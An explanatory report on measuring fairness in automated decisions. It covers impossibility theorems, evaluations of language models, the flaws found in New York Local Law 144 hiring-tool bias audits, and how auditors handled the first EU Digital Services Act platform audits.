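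The researchers also tested the idea on five real datasets covering school exams, loans, diabetes and US census data. For each of 32 combinations of an outcome and a characteristic such as sex or race, they looked for a set of people to select that would keep precision and both error rates within the margin. They found one in all but three cases. The results depended on more than the size of the base-rate gap. They found no solution for a German exam in Ukraine, where rural and urban students' base rates differed by 18 points, but found many for a New York commuting dataset with a gap of almost 21 points between racial groups. Base rates in the commuting dataset were closer to 50%, which makes the measures easier to reconcile.

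This shows that suitable selections exist, but not that an employer could find them, because the search used known outcomes and a hiring tool has to predict them. Kleinberg and colleagues had also proved that a tool can come close to meeting their three conditions only if the data are close to one of the two exceptions. The results are compatible because a five-point margin and a ten-point gap can both count as close.

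The margin can mislead because a tool can meet it just by selecting very few people. In the hiring example, a tool with the same precision that found only one in five qualified people would have false positive rates of 0.05 and 0.0125, which are within five percentage points of each other even though one is four times the other. Making the tool more accurate is a better way to meet the margin. If the original tool's false negative rate stayed at 0.2, raising its precision from 0.8 to about 0.92 in both groups would bring the false positive rates within five points.

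Even then the impact ratio would still be 0.4, because when two groups have equal precision and equal false negative rates, the ratio of their selection rates equals the ratio of their base rates. Bell and colleagues did not include selection rates among the measures they reconciled. Their findings are therefore encouraging for a law about error rates, but much less useful to an employer trying to satisfy the four-fifths rule.

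### Doubts about who is qualified

All of these results take the base rates as given, but the data used to calculate those rates may be wrong. Chouldechova warns that nobody observes all reoffending, only the cases the police learn of. She cites FBI statistics in which the police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from another, the measured base rates will differ even if behavior does not.

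Hiring data may be worse, because an employer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed, and a performance rating may reflect a manager's prejudice. Suppose that 40 people in group B were qualified but only 20 were recorded as qualified. If the tool selected the other 20 at the same rate as the rest of the 80 people recorded as unqualified, it selected one of them and rejected 19. It also rejected four of the 20 recorded as qualified. Its actual false negative rate in group B would be 23/40, or almost 58%, but an auditor would calculate 20% and conclude that the groups were equal.

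Adjusting the data does not reliably solve the problem. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a 2026 study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data to equalize the base rates. The result looked fair on the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when they checked it against data from audit studies, which are field experiments on discrimination.

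Base rates can also change in response to the decisions themselves. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, model people who change their behavior according to what they stand to gain or lose. An institution could then adjust the rewards or penalties until both groups had the same base rate, which would make equal precision compatible with equal error rates. But it might have to attach different consequences to the same decision, such as a larger fine for one group than for the other. This does not refute the earlier theorems, which hold base rates fixed.

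These doubts weaken the defense that a low impact ratio only reflects who is qualified. They also support using selection rates as a legal measure, because selection rates don't depend on disputed records of merit. But the doubts don't prove that the true base rates are equal, so a low ratio alone can't show whether the tool or the applicant pool is responsible.

### A moral and legal choice

Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend a measure. Penn and Patty explain that the statistics leave out whose errors matter and how much harm each error does.

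Law can supply some of those answers. In a follow-up article on COMPAS, ProPublica quoted the view that a score may be unbiased from the judge's perspective but biased from the defendant's. It also quoted law professor Danielle Citron as saying that due process exists to prevent false accusations. On that view, false positives deserve special weight in a criminal court. US employment law instead starts from selection rates. Criminal and employment law can reasonably use different measures because a mistake has different consequences in each.

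Green's *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) argues that choosing among formulas is not the whole problem. It proposes first examining the social inequalities that produce different base rates and the harm that a decision does, then asking whether a formal measure is appropriate. For hiring, this might mean asking why so few people in group B had the required qualification, or whether the job really needs it. These are good questions for a legislature or an employer, but they are too open-ended to serve as reliable criteria for an auditor.

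### General-purpose language models

The tool discussed so far has a single use and a known pool of applicants, but a language model such as the one behind ChatGPT might be used both to rank résumés and to edit emails. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that even a single fairness measure becomes unworkable for a model used this way. This argument is different from the theorems about base rates and would apply even if everyone agreed on which measure to use.

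Selection and error rates are calculated for a particular population, and a general-purpose model has no obvious one. A model that is fair in one population may be unfair in another with a different mix of people. The characteristics that matter also change with the task. A lender may need to ignore an applicant's sex, but a doctor may need to know whether a patient is pregnant, so removing such information from the model to protect borrowers could harm patients. Deleting references to sensitive characteristics from the training text is also impractical, because models can infer them from other clues in people's writing. Companies often connect several models as well, and combining fair models does not guarantee a fair system.

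Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop these claims mathematically, and that new approaches might get around them. They also say that the traditional measures cannot be reconciled even approximately in real-world settings, which seems to conflict with what Bell and colleagues found. Their main argument does not depend on that claim, and it is persuasive about a model in general but much less so about a particular use. If an employer has a language model screen applicants for one job, the pool of people and the decision are both definite, so an auditor can calculate an impact ratio as for any other tool. Anthis and colleagues themselves recommend evaluations tied to specific contexts.

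To evaluate a model more broadly, researchers often change a person's apparent identity and see whether the answer changes. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), by researchers at OpenAI, describes replaying a user's request to ChatGPT under a different name. This tests fairness toward the person using the chatbot, whereas a hiring audit tests fairness toward the people a tool ranks. A chatbot could do well on one test and badly on the other.

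It is sometimes right to treat groups differently. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) give the example of the US military draft, which applies to men and not women, so a correct answer about it has to distinguish between them. They tested ten models on 16,000 questions in which such differences matter and found that existing methods for reducing bias may make the answers worse. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) argues that models that do poorly on such tests may recognize the relevant difference but fall back on a simple rule of equal treatment. Results improved significantly across ten models when the models had to identify the difference before deciding, so a low score may partly reflect how the evaluator posed the question.

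The wording of prompts can reverse an audit's verdict. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, analysed 3,200 responses from one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. They used four kinds of prompt, such as a description of a job applicant or the continuation of a story, and counted how often the responses contained stereotyped words. For the worst-affected group, the rate was 23% with the story prompts and 4% with prompts for a human resources memo. An auditor who flagged any rate above 5% would have failed the model on the story prompts and passed it on the memo prompts. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that no threshold for calling a model unfair is universally accepted, so the auditor would also have had to choose the 5% limit.

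Vladimirova and colleagues propose that developers publish a "Fairness Card" listing the prompts, settings, groups, measures and thresholds behind any claim about fairness, including how they counted refusals to answer. This would let another evaluator repeat the test. They concede that a developer could still choose prompts that make its model look fair, and that people would still have to decide which harms matter.

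*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proposes regulating the process instead of requiring an outcome, such as a selection-rate ratio of at least 80%. Companies that supply models would have to study how their design choices affect fairness and disclose who uses the models. Companies that build products on those models would have to disclose how people use the products and evaluate them in that setting. A regulator can check far more easily whether a company has filed a disclosure or run an evaluation than whether its model is fair. But a company could meet all these requirements, find a large disparity and continue as before, unless another law limited disparities for that use.

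## How a formula fixed in law still gives different results

The city's rule requires impact ratios from every employer covered by Local Law 144, so employers can't choose among competing measures of fairness. This removes a large source of disagreement between auditors. But an impact ratio depends on which data go into it, which group serves as the comparison and what counts as being selected, and the rule leaves much of this open. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which uses the law as a case study, notes that auditors also have to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

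Gerchick and colleagues examined how auditors used this freedom. They collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 44 reports by 11 auditors. The reports contained 116 audits if the results for each tool and job position are counted separately. Three firms, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, produced more than half of the reports.

### The comparison group

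An impact ratio divides each group's rate by the highest rate of any group, so a correctly calculated ratio cannot exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1.

Most of these were DCI's audits of assessment software from the vendor HireVue, posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. DCI's way of combining data sometimes left a group other than the most selected one as the comparison. In the only other case, the auditor seems to have picked the comparison from groups that made up more than 2% of the data. The rule gives this some support, because it lets auditors leave smaller groups out of the impact ratio calculations, but it does not say whether such a group can still serve as the comparison. The answer can matter a lot, as in this invented example:

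| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Ratio with C as comparison | Ratio with A as comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 300 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| B | 400 | 168 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| C | 15 | 9 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

Group B falls below the four-fifths mark against C but not against A. An auditor has good reason to ignore C, because it has only 15 members, and if the tool had selected two fewer of them, A would have had the highest rate. But using a comparison group with a lower rate raises every ratio in the table and makes the disparities look smaller. If the whole table uses one comparison group, a reader can recover the ratios against the highest-rate group by dividing each ratio by the largest. For group B, this gives 0.84 / 1.20 = 0.70.

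The formula also assumes that applicants want the tool to select them. HackerRank, which sells coding tests, had its plagiarism-detection software audited, but being flagged by that software counts against an applicant. Suppose such a tool flags 10% of group A and 5% of group B. Counting flagged people as selected gives B a ratio of 0.5, as if B were the disadvantaged group. Counting unflagged people as selected instead gives A a ratio of 0.90 / 0.95 = 0.95. Gerchick and colleagues left HackerRank's tools out of their analysis of the ratios for this reason.

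### Groups below 2% of the data

In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) object that the 2% exclusion can remove the people most vulnerable to bias. Both work for Eticas.ai, a firm that sells bias audits. According to the census figures they cite, if a tool's applicants mirrored New York's population, an auditor could leave out six of the 14 combined race and sex groups: men and women who are Native American, Pacific Islander, or of two or more races.

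An auditor who uses the exclusion must explain why and must still publish the excluded group's size and its selection or scoring rate, so a reader can work out the missing ratio.

In a sample audit of a résumé-screening tool in DCWP's final rule, only Native American women have a ratio below 0.8, at 0.79. The tool selected 7 of the 17 who applied. They make up less than 1% of the data, so the auditor could omit their ratio, and the audit would then show no ratio below 0.8. Selecting one more of these women would have raised their ratio to 0.90, so the figure is weak evidence of bias. But if auditors omit it every year, a tool that consistently rejects Native American women may go unnoticed.

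### Whose applicants are in the data

An audit should normally use historical data, meaning records from the tool's actual use, and 75% of the reports did. The records can come from several employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before, but the rule sets no minimum share of the data that an employer must contribute. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection says in published answers that the employers need not have been hiring for the same type of job. It also sets no limits on the period or region the data covers, though the published summary should explain any restriction.

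Pooling data from several employers can hide a disparity at one of them. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women at one employer, so the ratio of women's to men's selection rates is 0.4. At the other employers, it selects 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women. In the pooled data, it selects 550 of 1,100 men and 520 of 1,100 women, a ratio of 0.95, which the first employer can post instead of its own 0.4.

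Pooling data across employers can also create a disparity that exists at no single employer. Suppose one employer's tool selects half of its 900 male and 100 female applicants, and another's selects a tenth of its 100 male and 900 female applicants. Each tool selects men and women at the same rate. Together they select 460 of 1,000 men and 140 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.30. Employers commonly set different cut-offs on the same software, so both kinds of distortion are plausible.

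Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data was in the audit it had posted. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suspect that the data in some published audits came from outside New York, because of its demographic mix. Some of the data may also be old. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors to 13 of 25 reports from 2023, and some of these appeared to cover the same period as the earlier report.

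Pooling may also explain the repeated results that the researchers call "silent duplicates". Reports from different employers sometimes described the same HireVue tools with many identical figures. *Null Compliance* argues that each employer must publish a unique report because each has to contribute its own data, but DCWP's notice describes the rule as letting several employers rely on the same audit.

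Duplicates also occurred within single reports, where DCI tested the same data at more than one threshold. In a report for Burlington, the result for multiracial women was the same whether only the top tier counted as selected or the top two did. That would happen if none of these women were in the middle tier, so it isn't necessarily a mistake. But duplicates of either kind mean that the 116 audits contain fewer than 116 independent pieces of evidence.

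### Test data and random scores

If an employer has too little historical data for a "statistically significant bias audit", the auditor may use test data, which the rule defines as any data that are not historical. About 16% of the reports used test data, and the researchers could not identify the type of data in another 9%.

The department has not said how much data is enough. DCWP's slides for auditors, *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), repeat the phrase about statistical significance without explaining it. Taken literally, the phrase makes little sense, because statistical significance is a property of a result. A sample of 200 applicants might be enough to establish a large disparity but not a small one. The department presumably meant that the sample should be reasonably large, but the auditor decides how large.

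The department set no requirements for test data either, to allow for flexibility and the development of best practices. Some of the resulting practices were poor. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that gave imaginary applicants scores from a random number generator. These scores are unrelated to race or sex, so in a large enough sample about half of every group will score above the median and every ratio will be close to 1, however the real tool treats people. In another audit, the test data produced identical selection rates for every group. A third, also based only on test data, included a color-coded dashboard that showed every result in green.

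The department also points employers that do not collect demographic data to test data. An employer can therefore avoid an audit of its real applicants by not asking about their race and sex, although it must explain in the summary why it did not use historical data.

### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Applicants don't always give their race or sex, even when employers ask. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants, and in several, applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. The rule leaves these applicants out of the ratios and requires only a count of them. Auditors cannot estimate the missing data because the department bars them from using software to infer an applicant's race or sex.

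Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing people could change a result. Suppose a group has a known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and another x applicants are of unknown group. If all x belonged to this group and the tool rejected every one, the group's selection rate would be as low as possible. If it selected every one, the rate would be as high as possible. The true rate therefore lies between:

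s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

Dividing a group's lowest and highest possible selection rates by the rate of the most selected group gives a range for its impact ratio. Suppose a group has 200 known applicants, 100 of whom were selected, another 50 applicants belong to an unknown group, and the most selected group's rate is 0.55.

- The reported ratio is 0.50 / 0.55 = 0.91.
- The lowest possible rate is 100 / 250 = 0.40, a ratio of 0.73.
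- The highest possible rate is 150 / 250 = 0.60, a ratio of 1.09.

A ratio of 1.09 means this group would have the highest rate and become the comparison group. The calculation is simplified because it holds the other group's rate at 0.55.

The two limits on a group's selection rate are always x / (a + x) apart, where a is the number of known members of the group and x is the number of unknown applicants. When a and x are equal, the range covers 50 percentage points. For very small groups it covers nearly every possible rate, so the published ratio is almost uninformative. The department's own sample audit has 250 people of unknown race or sex, about 9% of the total. It gives a ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants, but the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27.

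Across the audits that disclosed the number of people with missing data, 70% of the ratios had a lower limit below 0.8. This figure rests on the assumption that all the applicants with missing data belong to one group, which the researchers acknowledge is extreme and unlikely. When they instead divided these applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. In the worked example, a group that made up 40% of the known applicants would get 20 of the 50 unknown ones. Its ratio would then stay above 0.8, between 0.83 and 0.99.

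The milder figure may be too reassuring. Gerchick and colleagues reviewed research on demographic data in employment and concluded that people who leave these questions blank are unlikely to resemble those who answer. But both figures allow that the tool may have rejected every group member whose data is missing, which is also unlikely. An employer usually knows how many of the applicants with missing data its tool selected, and publishing that number would narrow the range. If the tool had selected 25 of the 50, the group's lowest possible rate would be 100 / 225, a ratio of 0.81.

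The 70% and 28% are therefore a reason to distrust a ratio slightly above 0.8 when many people are missing from it, but they don't estimate how many tools violate the four-fifths rule. One auditor nevertheless said that tools had "passed" its standards in audits where most applicants' data were missing. The researchers found no published audit by that firm that recorded any failure.

### When the median is not the cut-off

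For tools that score applicants, comparing the share of each group that scores above the median works well if the employer advances the top half, but many employers advance far fewer.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and 50 from each score above the median, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. The employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, 16 from one group and 4 from the other. The interview rates are 16% and 4%, a ratio of 0.25. The audit is still correct under the rule, and the employer can post the ratio of 1.0.

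Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, show that two groups with the same average and median scores can still advance at different rates. In one of their examples, both groups' scores follow a bell curve centered on 50, so the median-based ratio is 1 whatever the cut-off, but the standard deviations are 6 and 14. A cut-off of 64 advances about 16% of the more varied group and 1% of the other, while a cut-off of 36 advances about 84% of the more varied group and 99% of the other.

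Filippi and colleagues, who worked at Holistic AI, also had data on 77,460 real candidates from a recruitment company. The company had trained ten models that scored people from 0 to 100, with a cut-off of 50. For each model, the researchers compared the ratio at the median with the ratio at that cut-off, once for sex and once for ethnicity. In four of these 20 comparisons, one ratio was below 0.8 for some group and the other was not.

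| Model | Group | Ratio at the median | Ratio at the actual cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | 0.800 | 0.786 |
| 2 | Asian | 0.799 | 0.912 |
| 3 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.852 | 0.746 |
| 5 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.879 | 0.775 |

The difference for model 1 is trivial. For models 3 and 5, using the median missed a sizeable disparity, and for model 2 it showed one that the actual cut-off did not produce. The two ratios disagreed in only four of 20 comparisons, but the company's cut-off was in the middle of the scale, where they should be similar. They could differ much more for an employer that interviews only the top few percent.

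The final rule was an improvement on the city's first draft, because the draft's formula, which compared average scores, gave every group a ratio above 0.8 in all four cases.

Filippi and colleagues propose two replacements. One averages the impact ratio over every possible cut-off, and the other is the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. These can also disagree. For applicants of two or more ethnicities under model 3, the average was 0.83 and the share was 0.65, so with a limit of 0.8 for both, the group passes on the average but fails on the share. The researchers suggest calculating several measures, and say it is better to test the tool at the real cut-off when that is known. That seems right, though an employer that changes its cut-off from job to job would need a separate calculation for each.

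### Choosing favorable data

With so many choices open, someone could try several and publish the most flattering result. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) uses the term "d-hacking", short for "discrimination-hacking", for selecting a model because it looks fair on one particular sample. The name comes from "p-hacking", in which researchers rerun an analysis until something appears statistically significant. D-hacking can happen by accident, when a developer tests a model once and trusts the result.

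To demonstrate the problem, researchers trained four types of model on mortgage data from Boston, using software meant to reduce the gap between men's and women's approval rates. They randomly split the data into training and test sets ten times and measured the gap each time, in percentage points.

| Type of model | Average gap over ten splits | Gap on logistic regression's best split |
|---|---|---|
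| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 |

Logistic regression was the least fair of the four models on average, by a factor of about two, but it was the fairest on its best data split. A company that reported only that split would be giving an accurate figure that made the least fair model look like the fairest.

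Results can also vary by location. When Black and colleagues trained and tested logistic regression on applicants from Suffolk County, which includes Boston, the gap was 8.7 points. It was 30.6 points on applicants from a more rural area nearby. This is directly relevant to New York audits that use data from other employers or regions.

Choosing the time period would be enough to make a bad tool look good. Suppose each quarter's data has a 30% chance of showing every ratio above 0.8, and the quarters are independent. An auditor who can choose among five quarters then has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of finding at least one such result. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino point out that auditors rely on data that their clients provide, so the employer could also choose the quarter before the auditor sees anything.

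None of this proves that anyone in New York selected data to get a better result. Black and colleagues did not study the city's audits, and Gerchick and colleagues mention the risk without reporting a case. But an outsider who sees only the published summary could not tell whether this had happened. New York's rule does prevent two related tricks described in *Fairness Hacking* (2023): reporting only the fairness measures that a tool satisfies, and adding or removing characteristics such as race until the analysis looks good. The auditor must use the prescribed ratio and, apart from the 2% exclusion, the prescribed groups.

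### How common low ratios are

Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. In the earlier student search, only nine of 386 ratios (2.3%) were that low. The two findings are compatible because the first percentage is a share of audits and the second is a share of individual ratios.

A full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. If each had an independent 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, 42% of audits would have at least one ratio below that level (1 − (377/386)²³). This estimate is rough, because ratios within an audit are not independent and the comparison group's ratio is always 1, but it still accounts for most of the difference.

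The samples also differ. *Null Compliance* covered only the law's first months and removed duplicates. Gerchick and colleagues searched for a year longer, found far more reports, and kept repeated results. They also analyzed the ratios as published, so they may have missed more low ratios in audits that used the wrong comparison group. Neither study could include audits that employers chose not to post.

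A tool can be among the 53% without discriminating, because every group's rate is divided by the highest one, and with many groups the highest is often partly luck. Suppose a tool gives everyone a 50% chance of selection, and 100 people from each of the 14 combined groups apply. The highest and lowest rates will typically differ by about 17 percentage points, giving the lowest group a ratio of around 0.7. Chance matters less in larger groups, and none of the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparing all men with all women.

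Chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The researchers counted the breakdowns by sex, by race and by both as separate results, and 23% of these contained a ratio below 0.8. In 41% of those, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of the rate for White applicants. The rest showed no clear pattern.

### What the formula made possible

Outsiders could find most of these faults because the rule requires auditors to publish the figures used to calculate each ratio. The summary must give the number of applicants in each group and their selection or scoring rate. After public comments, the department also required the number of people whose group is unknown, which was needed to calculate the ranges for missing data.

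Because the audits shared a formula, Gerchick and colleagues could also combine audits from 11 firms into one dataset and check them against each other. They found selection rates that did not match the numbers in the same table, as well as the ratios above 1. If each auditor had picked its own measure of bias, readers would have struggled to tell errors from differences in method.

Readers can check these audits only to a limited extent, partly because employers leave out information the rule requires. In 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, although employers must publish it. In 62%, they could not identify the job, which the rule does not require employers to name. One vendor announced that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version apparently omitted the size of each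 group and any count of missing data, which a reader would need to test the claim.

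## How auditors fill the gaps the law leaves

New York prescribed the calculations for a bias audit but said little about who could do one or how they should get the data. The interviews in *Auditing Work* give the fullest account of how auditors used that freedom. The researchers sent 42 invitations and interviewed 16 people between July and December 2023. They also analyzed the 46 public comments that the department received in January 2023, in its last round of consultation.

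The comments came from 13 civil society groups, seven software developers, six employment law firms, four auditing firms and three employment platforms, among others. Few came from labor unions. Developers and platforms generally thought the law too broad, and one platform wanted to let a company's internal team replace the independent auditor. The auditing firms, which would gain business from independent audits, defended them.

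### Four jobs and a dispute over independence

The interviewees did very different work under the same law. Many did more than one of these four jobs:

- preparing a company for its audit, for example by organizing its data;
- carrying out the audit and writing the report;
- advising the company on how to reduce any bias;
- certifying that someone else had carried out an audit properly.

They disagreed about whether one person could do several of these jobs for the same client. Some thought an independent auditor should assess a tool and give no advice. For this reason, two who helped companies prepare for audits refused to call themselves auditors. Others saw no conflict, and one argued that working closely with clients had improved their data and therefore the audit. Two interviewees pointed out that US law is stricter in finance, where the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars auditors from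 selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

Many interviewees audited companies they already had a relationship with. Some employers did their early audits in-house, reasoning that another department of the same company counted as independent. Two interviewees said that broader consulting on responsible AI paid better than helping with audits, so an auditor who also sells advice has a financial reason to keep the client happy.

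### Getting data and interpreting the rules

The law places its duties on the employer, but the software vendor often holds the data. Auditors had to persuade vendors to share it, and confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers sometimes prevented its release. One auditor said they had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. Some clients handed over little until the first results suggested a problem.

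Other clients had never collected data on sex or ethnicity and believed that this made bias impossible. The department bars auditors from inferring these characteristics, but interviewees said the practice continued, often based on applicants' names. One client assumed that half its applicants were women because about half the US population is. That assumption can't produce a real impact ratio, because it doesn't show how many of the people the tool selected were women.

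Auditors also had to interpret the rules for their clients. Companies wanted to know whether the law covered their tools and whether an audit was worth the cost. One auditor could not tell whether the daily fine applied per missing audit or per applicant. Another objected to using the group with the highest selection rate as the comparison, because analysts traditionally choose the groups before they see the data, and choosing afterward undermines the usual statistical tests. The same auditor said the guidance barely discussed sampling, so someone acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results."

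These accounts show what can happen under the law but not how often. Several auditors with published audits declined to take part, and the large consulting firms are missing because they were not doing New York bias audits at the time. The interviews took place during the first six months of enforcement, when those involved were still learning. Some of the researchers had also submitted comments on the rules, so they were not neutral in that debate.

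### Auditing "systemic risk" in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits but gives auditors no formula like the one New York's auditors had. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people in the EU each month, about a tenth of the population. Article 34 requires the companies that run them to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, public debate and children. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks, and Article 37 requires them to hire an independent auditor to check whether they comply with these and many other duties.

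Most of the companies run social networks, marketplaces or search engines, but the regime now covers an AI chatbot too. In August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, added ChatGPT to the list as a very large search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Under the Commission's audit rules, the first audit period starts four months after a company is notified of its designation, so ChatGPT's should start around the end of 2026.

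The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets stricter rules on auditor independence than New York does. A platform may not hire an auditor that has sold it related services, such as consulting on its compliance with the Digital Services Act. But the platform still chooses the auditor, signs the contract and checks that the auditor meets the conditions.

For each duty, the auditor must reach one of three conclusions: "positive," "positive with comments" or "negative." An auditor who cannot do so with a high level of confidence must explain why. The auditor has to decide whether the platform's risk assessments identified its risks "diligently" and whether its measures to address them are "reasonable, proportionate and effective." The rules list what to examine but set no threshold for any of these words.

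### Benchmarks from the audited company

Under the rules, the platform must give the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance before the audit begins, and the auditor bases the missing audit criteria on them. If the platform meets its own benchmark but the auditor has reservations about that benchmark, the conclusion should be "positive with comments." A platform with a lenient benchmark can therefore expect to pass with comments when it might have deserved to fail.

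*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) describes how the accounting firm EY audited Facebook for the first round of Digital Services Act reports, published in late 2024. EY copied the text of the Act as its criteria and added "management's definition" of unclear terms where Facebook had one. Under its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation, and its report made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms.

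Facebook interpreted "without undue delay" in the rules on handling users' complaints as within 72 hours. It treated users as "frequently" posting illegal content once they had seven violations in a year, at which point it blocked them for 24 hours. Holznagel considers this benchmark surprisingly generous to offenders and found no instance of EY challenging any of Facebook's definitions.

EY had a practical reason for using the platform's own benchmarks. The first audits followed ISAE 3000, which rules out vague criteria, and two auditors are more likely to agree on whether a platform met a 72-hour limit than on whether it acted without "undue delay." But this lets the company under audit set the threshold for its own audit. Holznagel argues that Article 37 does not allow this, because it requires auditors to assess compliance with the Act, not with the platform's reading of it. On this view,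 auditors can use the platform's benchmarks to measure compliance but not to decide what the law means. The Commission's wording is loose enough to support either EY's approach or Holznagel's.

The lack of a shared definition also led one auditing firm, EY, to apply different criteria at different platforms. The Act bans advertising based on profiling when a platform knows with "reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how auditors handled this and two other duties in the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. At Facebook and Instagram, EY accepted the age that users gave. At YouTube, EY reported having "validated with reasonable accuracy" that the platform told minors from adults using various data sources, but it published no method or error rate. A 13-year-old who had entered a false birth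 date would count as an adult under the Facebook criterion but might count as a minor under the YouTube one.

Auditors also chose tests of different difficulty for the same requirement. The Act requires platforms to let users change how a recommendation system picks content for them. EY compared YouTube's recommendations before and after changing the settings. At Facebook and Instagram, it checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach. KPMG, which audited TikTok, wrote that it could not establish whether the settings had worked throughout the year, because it lacked evidence about all the changes to the system.

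TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits, while YouTube received positive ones based on claims that no published statistics supported. If this pattern is general, companies get better audit results when their auditors are less candid. But Solarova and colleagues studied only four reports, and the confidential versions may contain the missing details.

### How often auditors said no

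KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts the conclusions in the first two rounds of audits. KPMG is one of the auditors, so it has an interest in the subject, but the figures come from published reports that others can check.

| Conclusion on individual duties | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
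| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The shares add up to 100%, so they seem to leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. The overall opinions look much harsher than the table because a single negative conclusion is enough to make the overall opinion negative. In the second round, 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion, although the table alone would suggest that nearly every platform had done well.

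The duties concerning systemic risk had unusual results. In the second round, auditors reached these conclusions:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks (Article 34(1)) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider the factors that influence them (Article 34(2)) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce the risks (Article 35(1)) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

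Auditors gave more definite answers when the duty itself was more definite. For the duty to keep the documents behind a risk assessment, 87% of conclusions were positive without comments. For the duty to promptly tell people who reported content what the platform had decided and how to contest it, 43% were negative. Auditors were willing to fail a paying client when they could point to a late or missing notice.

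The auditors' comments suggest that platforms did better on assessing systemic risks than on sending notices because of what the auditors checked, although platforms may simply be better at assessing risks. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly checked procedures, such as whether a platform had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a response. The Act also requires an extra assessment before a platform launches a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on its risks. At least three auditors advised their clients to write clearer policies on when to do this assessment, but none of the three named a feature that should have had one. Naming one would have required them to decide what "critical" means.

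### Two auditors of X

The social network X is a rare case where two auditors assessed the same duty at the same company. FTI Consulting did the first audit. Although the Commission was already investigating whether X had breached its duties on systemic risk, FTI reached its own conclusions, which were negative on parts of Articles 34 and 35. No other first-round auditor gave any platform a negative conclusion on these articles.

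FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected its risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of the data risks but did not provide it. FTI also criticized X's policy of leaving some borderline posts online but showing them to fewer people. X had counted this only as a way to reduce risk, and FTI expected it to consider whether leaving the posts up might also create risk.

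X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these articles, citing the investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. For the second round it hired a different firm, BDO, which reached no conclusion on the duties under investigation. Of the 19 companies and services in both rounds, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

BDO was following its industry's usual practice. It belongs to the European Contact Group, a coalition that also includes EY, KPMG and Deloitte, the three firms that did 17 of the first 19 audits. The group advises auditors, in many cases, not to reach a conclusion on a duty the Commission is investigating, because the Commission may have important evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later disagrees with them.

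The official reason for skipping duties under investigation is weak, because an auditor can never rule out that someone else knows more, and the Commission's rules require "high but not absolute" confidence. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that permits auditors to skip these duties, and argues that an investigation should prompt more testing. FTI's audit also shows that it was possible to reach a conclusion. Skipping these duties leaves the public without an independent opinion where regulators most doubt compliance.

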